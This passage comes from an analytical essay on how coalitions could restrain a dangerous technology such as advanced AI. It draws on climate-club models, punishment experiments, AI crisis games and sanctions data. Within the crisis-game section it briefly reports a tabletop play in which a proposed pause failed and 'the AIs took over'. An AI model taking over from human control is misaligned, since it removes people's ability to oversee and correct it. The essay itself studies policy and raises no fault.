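So retaliation doesn't have to break up a club. But the tariffs in this model are much larger than the ones Nordhaus tested, and a club with small tariffs might withstand retaliation less well. India and Indonesia are also nearly indifferent about membership at the highest price, so the club could lose them if the penalty were slightly weaker.

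Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also assume that the founders keep their promises. They check that each founder ends up better off than it is today, but not that it would lose by leaving. A founder might therefore prefer to drop its carbon price while the others keep theirs. The table shows what a founding group could achieve if it stayed united.

In the same model, border taxes that aren't tied to club membership achieve little. If each government simply taxes the carbon in its imports, global emissions fall by another 1.3%, which is only 3.4% of the further cut that full cooperation would bring. The tax depends on an industry's average emissions across a country, so no single firm can lower its bill much by becoming cleaner. It also doesn't reach goods that never cross a border, and industries that trade little produce more than 80% of the emissions from production. The tax also reduces demand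 for fossil fuels, which makes them cheaper, so countries such as Russia and Saudi Arabia burn more. Tariffs therefore cut emissions far more when they are a threat that countries can avoid by joining the club than when they simply tax the carbon in imports.

### Smaller demands and larger rewards

A club that can't impose a large enough penalty can ask for less. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) proposes a design in which a small first tier sets its own carbon price and everyone else has to charge a fixed fraction of that price or face tariffs. The first tier sets the fraction just low enough that the others comply and don't start a trade war.

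With the EU and the United States in the first tier, the fraction is 43%. The first tier charges 60% of the worldwide harm from a ton of emissions, so the others charge about 26%. The world then achieves 32% of the efficient cut in emissions, compared with 7% if every country acts alone and 9% if the EU and the United States form an ordinary club that no other country joins. First-tier countries are willing to charge more because each extra dollar adds 43 cents to the price everywhere else. Iverson compares this to matched donations to a charity.

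The comparison with 9% makes the tiered club look better than it should, since Farrokhi and Lashkaripour find that an ordinary club with the same founders could attract the whole world. Iverson designed the tiered club for the case in which an ordinary club couldn't do that. The tiered club also depends on its two founders being able to hold each other to the deal. Iverson finds that if one of them is "too big to punish", as earlier modeling suggested the United States might be, the club achieves only 16% of the efficient cut.

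Rewards can also make a club grow. One agent-based simulation works through the decisions of 141 actors in turn, counting the EU as one, and repeats until nobody else wants to join. Members must spend 1% of their GDP on cutting emissions, and they get better access to one another's markets. The club puts no tariffs on outsiders. A few "enthusiastic" countries start the club at a loss, and the rest join only if they come out ahead.

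Larger rewards for members attract many more countries. When a club of the EU and the United States adds about 0.3% to each member's GDP, roughly what economists expected from a real transatlantic trade deal, clubs founded by either attract China. At 0.6%, a club founded by the EU also attracts India and Indonesia. At 0.75%, almost every founding group the modelers tried grows to include the whole world. Membership tends to rise in two jumps, first when a few large economies join and then when nearly everyone else follows.

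The number of founders matters much less than their economic weight. A club founded by thirty of the countries most vulnerable to climate change recruits only China, even with the largest reward. Founders do better if they also promise to cut emissions further whenever another country joins. With the middle-sized reward, these promises let every founding group grow into a club covering around 80% of global emissions. When the modelers added political friendships and recent military disputes, most results changed little, but deals between large emitters became harder, mainly because of China's disputes with the United States and India. Iran stayed out even with the largest reward. The modelers assumed that members comply and that everyone believes their promises.

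Nordhaus leaves out payments between members because he thinks they make a club unstable. Suppose three countries share a surplus of 300 equally. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and two countries can overturn any new division in the same way. Dutta and Mateen (2025) find instead that payments can enlarge a club. In their model, a club without payments has at most three members. If members can pay outsiders, it grows to half of all countries, and if outsiders can pay as well, one possible outcome is that every country joins.

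All of these models cover a single decision or period. *Climate Club Futures* (Nordhaus, 2021) extends the analysis to many periods and finds that tariffs and rapid progress in clean technology can achieve deep cuts together, but neither can alone. Tariffs alone fail because the cuts are too expensive, and technology alone fails because countries still free-ride. Cheaper clean energy reduces what a country gains by staying out, until a tariff that members are willing to impose can outweigh that gain.

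### The European levy and the G7 club

The nearest thing to a climate club in practice is the EU's carbon border levy, which took full effect in January 2026. Importers pay for the emissions from making steel, cement, aluminum, fertilizer, electricity and hydrogen (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). The levy is meant to make foreign producers "face the same carbon costs as EU producers" (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*). The EU created it to replace the free emission permits that had protected its industry from competitors with lower carbon costs (Neder, *A guide to the EU CBAM*, 2026). It is phasing out those permits between 2026 and 2034 (CMS, *CBAM implementation package published and proposals for future expansion*).

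So the levy mainly protects European firms and is only secondarily a way to change other countries' policies. It still partly resembles a climate club. *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma* notes that EU institutions have repeatedly described it as a way to prompt other countries to adopt equally strict policies. According to Haas's *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (2026), rules from November 2026 let importers deduct carbon prices that producers have already paid abroad, explicitly including those paid under Turkey's new trading system. A government that charges its own exporters for carbon can therefore keep money that would otherwise go to the EU.

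The levy is also expanding. Norway and Iceland will apply it from January 2027, as The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026) reports. On December 1, 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed that from 2028 the levy will also cover 417 products further down the supply chain, according to The News International's *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee* (2026).

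The levy still resembles the border tax that did poorly in simulation more than the club that did well. A country pays only on the goods it sells to Europe, and only in proportion to their emissions. Nordhaus pointed out that such a duty would reach little of American coal power, because the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. The EU has fixed some of the weaknesses by deducting foreign carbon prices and using individual producers' emissions where it can. But the charge is too narrow to make a whole economy change its policy. Turkey's emissions trading system is an encouraging sign, although Turkey may have had other reasons for pricing carbon.

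The G7 governments agreed in December 2022 to found the Climate Club, a forum for cooperation on industrial emissions with no common carbon price and no tariff on outsiders. In Nordhaus's model, a club without a penalty has no members, but governments were willing to join this one, presumably because membership required so little.

*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) recommends tariffs both on non-members and on members that fall behind. Small developing emitters would get lower tariffs and a later deadline, while the largest emitters would get no concessions. Governments have not yet tried such a club, so the prediction that a modest tariff can bring in nearly every country remains untested.

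### When the prize is strategic power

The main lesson of the climate models is that the penalty for staying out has to grow with the gain from staying out. This should hold for any technology, but the condition is much harder to meet when the technology brings power over other states.

A trade penalty can't take away more than a country gains from trade. In the model of Chowdhry and colleagues, sanctions by the whole world would have reduced Iran's welfare by 4.88%, which over ten years adds up to about half a year of national consumption. In Roussel and colleagues' AI race, deterring the laggard took an expected penalty of about 8% of the value of winning. Together, these figures suggest that sanctions of that kind would deter the laggard only if it valued winning at less than about six years of its national consumption. A government that expects the winner to dominate it permanently could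 easily value winning more than that. This is a rough calculation, and a full embargo would hurt more than the sanctions of 2012 did.

In Nordhaus's model, the United States saves $8.2 billion by staying out, however many others have joined. Each new member therefore increases the penalty for staying out but not the gain, which is why each one makes others more likely to join. With a weapon or a decisive technology, the gain may rise as the coalition grows, because either is worth more to a state when its rivals have given it up. In the twenty-state example, an outsider gained 10 and the coalition needed eight members to attract the next one. If each member's restraint adds 0.5 to that gain, the coalition needs sixteen. If it adds 1 or more, no number of members is enough, and the last states outside have the strongest reason to stay out.

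Climate clubs can also do a lot of good without including everyone. With a $25 target and a 1% tariff, Nordhaus's club leaves out six regions and still produces gains of $34 billion a year. A coalition to restrain a technology may achieve very little if even one state outside it can build something that endangers everyone. Nordhaus mentions that a catastrophic threshold in climate damage would raise problems that his model doesn't cover. The same difficulty applies to Iverson's tiers, because a country that charges 43% of the full carbon price makes a real contribution, while one that observes 43% of a ban might still build the dangerous system. Tiers would suit a technology better if the danger depended on how much of it a state had.

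Some of the results carry over more easily. A few large economies can start a coalition that many small ones can't, and a stricter limit can reduce restraint worldwide if it drives too many states away. The founders' unity is also an assumption in these models, and would be harder to maintain among rivals who each wanted the technology for themselves.

Nordhaus's later work suggests reducing the gain from staying out as well as raising the penalty. For carbon, technical progress does this by making clean energy cheaper. Progress in a dangerous technology usually increases the gain from staying out, because it makes the technology easier to build. A restraint coalition would then have to raise its penalties over time or use supply controls to keep the technology expensive for outsiders.

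## Laboratory experiments on punishment and joining

Most of the models so far either assume that coalition members will impose their penalties or calculate when a self-interested state would. In laboratory experiments, people make that choice with real money. The players are mostly students and the sums are small, but experimenters can measure the effect of changing one rule while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with real sanctions or treaties.

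### People pay to punish free-riders

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into anonymous groups of four. In each round, a player gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so it is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player gets 44 and the others get 24 each.

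In one version of the game, the round ends there. In the other, players see what everyone contributed and can pay to punish one another. Each punishment point takes away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. The first point costs the punisher one token, later points cost more, and ten points cost 30 tokens in total. If players cared only about their own earnings, they would never punish, so the threat of punishment would deter no one and nobody would contribute in either version.

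The students played ten rounds of each version, some starting with punishment and some without it.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

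Contributions jumped as soon as players could punish and dropped as soon as they couldn't. By the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the players in fixed groups contributed everything they had. When punishment wasn't possible, 53% of the same players contributed nothing.

In the fixed groups, players who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points on average. That would cut a free-rider's earnings from 44 tokens to about 14, far below the 32 available from cooperating.

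These results suggest that second-order free-riding is less of a problem than theory implies. Many people in the reshuffled groups paid to punish even though they had almost nothing to gain from making someone behave better, since they would probably be playing with other people in the next round. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free-riders, but governments may not punish for the same reason. The European officials who met Gerard Smith in 1979 seem to have been thinking about their exports and their relations with Pakistan.

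The price of punishment also helped, because punishing together was cheaper. One player who imposes seven points pays 16 tokens, but three players who split them pay only 8 in total. Sanctions, however, don't reliably become cheaper when more states join, as the Iranian case showed.

A free-rider in this game stays weak, unlike an outsider that has completed a dangerous technology. It gets at most 12 tokens more than it would by cooperating, the others can take away all its earnings, and it begins the next round with the same 20 tokens as everyone else.

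### When low contributors punish cooperators

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each punishment point cost the punisher one token and took three from the target.

In every city, students punished people who contributed less than they did. Some also punished people who contributed as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities students punished high contributors as harshly as low ones.

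| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no statistically significant difference in the other five. Students in Muscat gained nothing from being able to punish, even though they contributed slightly more than the Boston students when nobody could punish.

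Each additional point of average antisocial punishment in a group was associated with a drop of about 2.2 tokens in later contributions, or 1.3 tokens when comparing groups in the same city. Each additional point aimed at free-riders was associated with an increase of only about 0.5 tokens. By these figures, it takes roughly three or four points of punishment aimed at free-riders to offset one point aimed at cooperators. These are correlations, because nobody assigned groups to punish antisocially. Herrmann and colleagues did control for each group's first-round contributions, so the result doesn't simply reflect groups that contributed little from the start.

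Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment, in which people punish cooperators. People who had been punished in one round punished cooperators more in the next, presumably because they guessed that cooperators had punished them. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

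There are no international police and few courts that can compel a powerful government, so a restraint coalition should perhaps expect results closer to those from Athens than those from Boston. A government under sanctions also knows exactly who imposed them, while the students had to guess. This supports McCabe and Rand's theoretical result that punishment gives cooperators no advantage once defectors can punish too. A sanctioned government may not want revenge as much as an annoyed student does, but it would have a strategic reason to retaliate, which is to deter others from joining in.

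### Groups often pass up the rule that works

Unlike states, players in these experiments couldn't choose their own rules. A treaty with a tipping point should hold together better than one that relies on goodwill. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) let groups of five German students vote on whether to play a game with a tipping point or one that relied on goodwill.

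In the ordinary game, each player either keeps 5 tokens or contributes them, and each contribution gives all five players 2 tokens each. Each player gets 10 if everyone contributes and 5 if nobody does, but a player always does better by keeping the 5. In the tipping game, players who keep their tokens get no share of the benefits, so they always end up with 5. A player therefore does better by contributing if at least two others do, and each player still gets 10 if everyone contributes. A second version charges contributors 2 extra tokens, so a player does better by contributing only if at least three others do, and each player gets 8 if everyone contributes.

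Twenty groups chose between the ordinary game and the first tipping game, and twenty others chose between the ordinary game and the more expensive tipping game. Each group voted four times by simple majority and played five rounds after each vote.

When the tipping game had no extra charge, 11 groups chose it at once, the other nine switched to it at the second vote, and none went back. With the charge, every group began with the ordinary game and ten never left it, even though contributions in that game fell from 62% in the first round to 5% by the twentieth. The groups that switched to the tipping game soon cooperated fully and earned more. Even players who had voted against switching usually earned more after the others outvoted them.

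Groups that cooperated fairly well in the ordinary game were the least likely to leave it. Their modest early success seems to have kept them hoping for the full 10 tokens. Governments could make the same mistake with a voluntary limit on a technology, which looks less burdensome than a treaty with penalties as long as everyone complies.

The tipping game also depends on excluding free-riders from the benefits. A coalition can exclude outsiders from trade or shared facilities, but not from safety, because an outsider is also safer when everyone else holds back.

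### Linking trade to cooperation

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders wouldn't retaliate against a climate club's tariffs. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) think a promise not to retaliate wouldn't be credible, because retaliating is in an outsider's interest. In their model, retaliation raises the tipping point, the share of other countries that must join before joining pays, to more than half. A country that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not is therefore safer staying out.

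In one experiment, groups of five students could keep trade separate from a public good or link the two. In a linked group, contributors and non-contributors put tariffs on each other. When trade is valuable and there is no link, everyone gets 22 tokens a round if all contribute and 17 if nobody does. With the link, a lone contributor gets 2 and a lone holdout gets 13, and a player earns more by contributing if at least three of the other four do. When trade is worth less, a player in a linked group earns more by contributing only if all four others do.

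In half of the groups, a single vote was enough to impose the link on everyone, and all players could then choose whether to contribute. In the others, the link needed three votes out of five, or four when trade was worth less, and the players who voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds. Each row of the table covers 20 groups.

| Value of trade | Votes needed for the link | Groups that chose it, first vote | Groups that chose it, last vote | Contributions in linked groups, after first vote | After last vote |
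|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | One | 80% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| High | Three, with commitment | 50% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Low | One | 100% | 75% | 58% | 72% |
| Low | Four, with commitment | 40% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Groups that kept trade separate contributed between 17% and 45% in the same phases. Linking therefore raised contributions a lot when enough players committed themselves first. When one player could start the link alone, the result depended on how much trade was worth. With valuable trade, 15 of the 19 groups that tried the link cooperated very successfully. With less valuable trade, all 20 groups tried it and fewer than half succeeded. The linked groups still earned somewhat more on average than the groups that kept trade separate (12.4 tokens a round against 9.9 after the last vote), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Failure also tended to last, and only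 three of 18 failures were followed by a recovery.

In further sessions, players decided on the link by majority vote but didn't have to contribute afterwards. They did no better than groups in which one player could impose the link. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority.

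A restraint coalition would therefore do better to line up its members before it threatens anyone. But this takes time. Only 40% to 50% of the groups that needed several votes chose the link at the first opportunity, even though voting for it carried little risk. Slow agreement does limited harm when the problem is carbon, but an outsider could use the years of delay to finish a weapon or train a dangerous AI model.

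The commitment was also unusually binding, since players who had voted for the link could not cheat until the next vote, whereas a government can break a treaty it has signed. The stakes were low too. At €0.04 a token, a student in a group that always cooperated would earn €5 more over the whole session than one in a group that never did. With more at stake, people might think harder about the tipping point, or they might be less willing to trust the others.

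### Crisis games about advanced AI

Crisis games come closer to the actual decision, because participants play governments facing a rival that is building advanced AI. But they are much weaker as experiments, since they usually have no comparison group and the players don't gain or lose anything from the policies they argue for.

The longest published series of games is Intelligence Rising. A game typically lasts four to five hours and has four teams, which play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years, reports that races were destabilizing and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing the risks. These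 findings rest on what the facilitators noticed, and they may have been more likely to notice some patterns than others because the game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk.

RAND, an American research organization, runs shorter exercises in which players advise the US president. In the scenario described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI (AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people) within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has built AGI and asks for government support. Over six runs, players who worried most about falling behind China recommended countering its program or speeding up the American one. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The more strongly players believed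 that the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage, the more seriously they considered measures that could destabilize relations with China.

Nobody in this scenario had proposed a limit, so China hadn't refused one. But the players had the same facts and still disagreed about whether to restrain the rival, outrun it or bargain with it. A coalition's members could disagree in the same way, which would make it hard for them to agree on a penalty.

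*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten more RAND exercises, with 119 participants who included senior officials. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. According to a short summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), containing the AI capabilities looked infeasible, and players focused on medical countermeasures and detecting threats. If that summary is accurate, officials who think a technology has already spread may not even try to restrain outsiders. These results are not forecasts, since Girven, who works on the RAND series, describes its goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

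Two plays of the AI Futures tabletop exercise included a proposed pause. In one, the United States led the effort and China accepted, because it would probably have lost the race otherwise. In the other, China wanted the pause and the United States refused. China had little to offer a country that was ahead in computing power, and even trading partners such as Brazil wouldn't back its proposal for fear of opposing the United States. The pause failed and the AIs took over. The two games are limited evidence, because the designers had decided in advance which government would be cautious, and China might have done better by bargaining harder from the start. But they suggest that a coalition has far more trouble when the state that refuses the limit is also ahead in the race.

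## Sanctions statistics: how often penalties change behavior

The students in these experiments risked a few euros. Governments often have much more at stake when they threaten or impose economic sanctions, which they have done well over a thousand times since 1945. Researchers have collected the cases in three main datasets. Few of the cases concern a dangerous technology, so the overall success rates are only a starting point.

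### Three datasets and what they count as success

The oldest of the three comes from Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues' *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) and begins with the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the demand and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. A case counts as a success if the result is at least 9 out of 16. That is a low bar, since a 9 means that the senders (the states imposing the sanctions) partly achieved their goal and the sanctions made a modest contribution.

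The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset includes threats that governments never carried out and ordinary trade disputes, which make up 48% of its cases. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) give several success rates in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, because the rate depends on whether a negotiated settlement counts as a success and on how 388 cases that were ongoing or had no clear outcome are treated.

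The largest collection of sanctions data is the Global Sanctions Data Base, which Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) use in *Economic Sanctions* to review the whole field. Its success ratings are based mainly on public documents and on what those who imposed the sanctions announced when they lifted them. A government that is dropping sanctions after many years has a reason to call them a success.

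| Dataset | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 174, from 1914 to 2000 | A score of at least 9 out of 16 | 34% |
| TIES, strict definition | 1,412, from 1945 to 2005 | The target gives in, fully or partly | 27% of all cases, 38% of those with a known outcome |
| TIES, loose definition | The same | The target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 41% of all cases, 56% of those with a known outcome |
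| Global Sanctions Data Base | 1,547, from 1950 to 2023 | The sender's official statements | 30% to 50%, according to EXEL Magazine |

The same TIES cases can support a success rate of 27% or 56%. According to *The global sanctions data base* (2020), which introduced the third dataset, the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell.

How often sanctions work depends heavily on what the senders demand. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, sanctions worked 51% of the time when the demand was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner. Attempts to weaken a country's military potential, probably the closest category to restraining a dangerous technology, worked in 9 of 29 cases. In seven of those nine, the senders also used covert action or used or threatened military force. Sanctions alone therefore have few recorded successes against the kind of program a restraint coalition would worry about.

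### Do coalitions do better than single states?

For years the evidence seemed to show that sanctions didn't work better when the countries imposing them cooperated. At least four studies of earlier versions of the Hufbauer data found that the successful cases had the least cooperation among senders. In *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions*, Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1999) observed that multilateral sanctions can do more economic damage than unilateral ones and still achieve less politically.

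Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, tested one possible explanation, that governments form coalitions only over the hardest disputes, and found no sign of it: cooperation was no more common in disputes over territory or between old enemies. Without an international organization's backing, targets conceded less to a coalition than to a state acting alone, but when an organization backed the sanctions, more cooperation brought larger concessions. The second result is weaker because only 24 cases had that backing.

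Drezner also considered smuggling, but targets lost more when more countries joined, so the sanctions did hurt them. The problem seems to have been that governments changed their minds, and a target that expects this has good reason to wait. In early 1980 the United States stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan, and Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to take advantage by selling more. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and then Canada also began to sell more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tons that year, and President Reagan ended the embargo three months after taking office.

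An international organization can make waiting less attractive. It can compensate members that lose a lot of trade, as the coalition against Iraq did for Jordan and Turkey, and it lets each member see that the others are still taking part. A government can also cite the organization when its own exporters complain. This is consistent with the laboratory finding that linking trade to cooperation worked best when a majority had committed first.

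Later data were more favorable to coalitions. In their 2007 edition, Hufbauer and colleagues found that the average level of cooperation was the same in successes and failures, but higher in successes when the demand was major. Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, repeated the comparison with TIES and found that multilateral sanctions worked more often. In the updated TIES data, 51% of multilateral sanctions succeeded under the strict definition, compared with 31% of unilateral ones.

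Bapat and Morgan tested three explanations for the older result, and the one that held up concerns the number of issues at stake. Suppose two governments demand that a third stop enriching uranium and release its political prisoners, but one cares mainly about the uranium and the other about the prisoners. If the target frees the prisoners, the government that cared about them loses interest and much of the pressure is gone. The target can't split the two governments this way if their only demand is to stop enrichment. When there are several demands, a coalition should do better than a single state only if an institution holds its members to all of them.

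This is a reason for a restraint coalition to make a single demand and put an institution in charge of making it. The importance of institutions also holds up under different statistical methods. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested many combinations of variables and found that only the involvement of an international institution and severe losses for the target predicted success at every stage.

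Institutions may get too much credit for the success of sanctions, since governments probably take a dispute to one when they already agree. The UN Security Council is the most powerful of these institutions, but any permanent member can veto its sanctions. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* that Russia has recently blocked sanctions on Niger and stopped the renewal of those on Mali. A coalition that wanted to restrain a permanent member, or a close partner of one, would need to use another body.

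### Economic damage and political results

Multilateral sanctions seem to do more economic damage than unilateral ones. Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2015) compared economic growth in 160 countries between 1976 and 2012, 67 of which came under sanctions at some point. Multilateral sanctions lowered a target's annual growth per person by more than 2 percentage points. The effect lasted ten years and left the economy about 25.5% smaller than it would have been. Sanctions by the United States alone lowered growth by 0.75 to 1 point for seven years, for a total loss of 13.4%, but this total was not statistically significant.

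If the multilateral loss grows evenly, it totals about 1.3 years of output over the decade. That is more than twice the half year implied by Chowdhry and colleagues' model, in which the whole world sanctions Iran. The 1.3-year estimate may be too high, because countries under international sanctions are often at war or falling apart for other reasons. Felbermayr and colleagues complain that much of the research on sanctions ignores this problem.

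Sanctions that cause larger economic losses tend to succeed more often, up to a point. In the Hufbauer data, the average target lost 3.3% of its national product when sanctions succeeded and 1.6% when they failed. These averages exclude Iraq, which lost roughly half of its prewar output after invading Kuwait in 1990 and still refused to withdraw. A government that sees a weapon as essential to its survival can endure heavy losses, especially if it can pass most of the hardship on to its population. Hufbauer and colleagues report that sanctions succeeded 47% of the time against democracies and 28% of the time against autocracies.

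Sanctions that succeeded in weakening a country's military potential had been in place for 6.2 years on average. Half of all TIES cases end within a year, but those include threats and trade disputes that governments settled quickly. An outsider that needs three years to finish a technology, as in the earlier example, would finish it before most of the penalty arrived.

### Russia and the countries that kept trading

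The sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 are the most comprehensive that any coalition has placed on a major economy. The United States, Canada, most of Europe and American allies in East Asia took part. By the end of 2023, no country in Central or South America, Africa or the Middle East had joined the sanctions.

Yalcin and colleagues measured the effect of sanctions on trade with Russia using a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from the size of their economies and the barriers between them. Russia's trade with the countries that imposed sanctions fell by about 24% relative to its trade with those that didn't, a drop they call relatively small. The effect varied a lot across the coalition. It was largest for American and Canadian sanctions and smallest for British and Japanese ones. Even within the European Union, which adopts its sanctions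 jointly, trade fell much more for Sweden, the Czech Republic and Poland than for Malta, Estonia and Latvia.

Other countries bought what the coalition refused to buy. China and India took 26% of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75% in the first quarter of 2023, according to figures that Felbermayr and colleagues quote. Some of this is ordinary diversion, in which a seller that loses one customer cuts its price and finds another. But Yalcin and colleagues estimate that Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than diversion can explain, so trade barriers between Russia and these countries must have fallen too. They think Russia may have gained enough from this to offset or even exceed its losses.

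That last suggestion is speculative. The estimates are relative, the war may have distorted the trade figures, and the data cover only the first two years. Still, the sanctions can't have put as much pressure on Russia as the coalition's size suggests.

When a coalition sanctions a target but not the countries that keep trading with it, each new member makes staying out more profitable, because the target has fewer partners left and has to offer them better terms. Argentina's 25% premium is an example. A climate club creates the opposite incentive, since its penalty tariffs make staying out more expensive with each new member. A sanctions coalition may therefore never reach the theory's tipping point unless it also penalizes countries that trade with the target.

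The United States extends its sanctions to foreign firms through extraterritorial rules, which apply American law to what those firms do abroad. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion for handling transactions for countries under American sanctions. Such pressure can work. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that Cuba has lost considerably more from reduced trade with third countries than from the American embargo itself. The 2011 and 2012 sanctions on Iran focused on payments to its central bank rather than on the ships carrying its oil. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, credits this focus with closing off Iran's alternatives.

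Hufbauer and colleagues are much more skeptical, arguing that coercing allies into cooperating over Iran and Libya did great harm to American foreign policy and never worked. Both views could be right. A foreign bank may obey because it fears losing access to dollars, while its government resents the rule and looks for ways around it, and China and India are also harder to threaten than a bank.

### The programs that nobody started

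All of these success rates leave out governments that behaved differently because they expected sanctions. Suppose 100 states would like to build a forbidden weapon, but 80 of them depend so heavily on the sanctioning state that they would lose more from sanctions than the weapon is worth to them. If everyone believes the threat, those 80 never start, and the other 20 start, suffer the sanctions and carry on. A dataset of imposed sanctions would show 20 failures and no successes, even though the threat prevented 80% of the programs.

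Because of a selection effect, sanctions fall mostly on the states least likely to yield to them. The TIES dataset captures part of this effect by including explicit threats. If settlements are included, 262 of its 576 successes came before anyone imposed sanctions. But no dataset records the governments that quietly drop an idea before anyone threatens them.

Nicholas Miller looked for these missing cases in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), using data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American sanctions over nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring the technology to make bomb fuel, and the United States began to use them regularly. Miller finds that since then sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programs already under way but have deterred other states from starting one, which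 helps explain why fewer states have tried.

Miller argues that states that rely on American trade, aid or military protection tend not to start nuclear weapons programs because they have more to lose. Since the late 1970s, the states that went ahead have mostly been isolated ones with little to lose, so sanctions on them have failed.

Miller also studied South Korea and Taiwan, which started nuclear weapons programs before the threat of sanctions was credible. Both relied on the United States for protection against a hostile neighbor, and both backed down in the 1970s when American officials threatened to withdraw support. Taiwan later resumed its work, and the United States stopped it again in 1988. Pakistan had also started early, but it was less dependent on the United States and didn't back down. The Hufbauer data show a similar pattern across many kinds of dispute. Sanctions succeeded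 in 46% of cases when the sender and target had been on cordial terms, and in 19% when they had been antagonists.

It's hard to tell how much of the decline in nuclear programs is due to sanctions. States that depend on American protection have less need for a bomb. Suppliers also tightened their export controls in the same decade, and most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Miller tries to separate these influences statistically, but the influences changed at around the same time and often affected the same countries.

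If Miller is right, a restraint coalition has to make its threat credible before outsiders invest in the technology, and its members need to be countries that outsiders depend on. Such threats are promising against small and middle-sized states that trade with the coalition and rely on it for security. They are of little help against a rival great power or any state whose program is already well advanced. In AI, some of the most important outsiders could be rival great powers with well-advanced programs.

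### When giving in brings no relief

A sanction puts pressure on a government only if it expects the sanction to end when it complies. The participation condition in the theory took this for granted. Suppose there is a chance r that the penalty P applies even to a state that gives up the technology. The outsider then gives it up only if

G < (p − r) × P + B

If a target has an 80% chance of suffering a penalty of 10 for going ahead, and no chance of suffering it for complying, the threat gives the coalition 8 units of leverage. If the target has a 60% chance of being penalized even when it complies, that leverage falls to 2. Making the penalty harsher doesn't help much when the target expects to suffer it either way.

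Iacoviello argues that many recent sanctions have this defect, because governments increasingly use them as permanent tools of rivalry. The American limits on China's access to advanced chipmaking technology are one example, since few people expect any change in Chinese policy to end them. Such a target will spend its money on substitutes and evasion. Old sanctions also tend to linger, as the American embargo on Cuba has since the 1960s. Even relief already granted may not last. In 2018 the United States restored its sanctions on Iran while Iran was still observing the 2015 nuclear deal.

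Libya shows that a believable offer to lift sanctions can help change a state's behavior. It surrendered its nuclear and chemical weapons programs in 2003, and Hufbauer and colleagues count the promise of relief as an important reason. Libya may therefore be an exception to Miller's rule about programs already under way. It could hand over equipment that inspectors could see and remove. A coalition would find it harder to offer relief for giving up a technology that a state could hide or quickly rebuild, because its members would want to keep the penalties until they were sure the technology was gone.

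## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its record against outsiders

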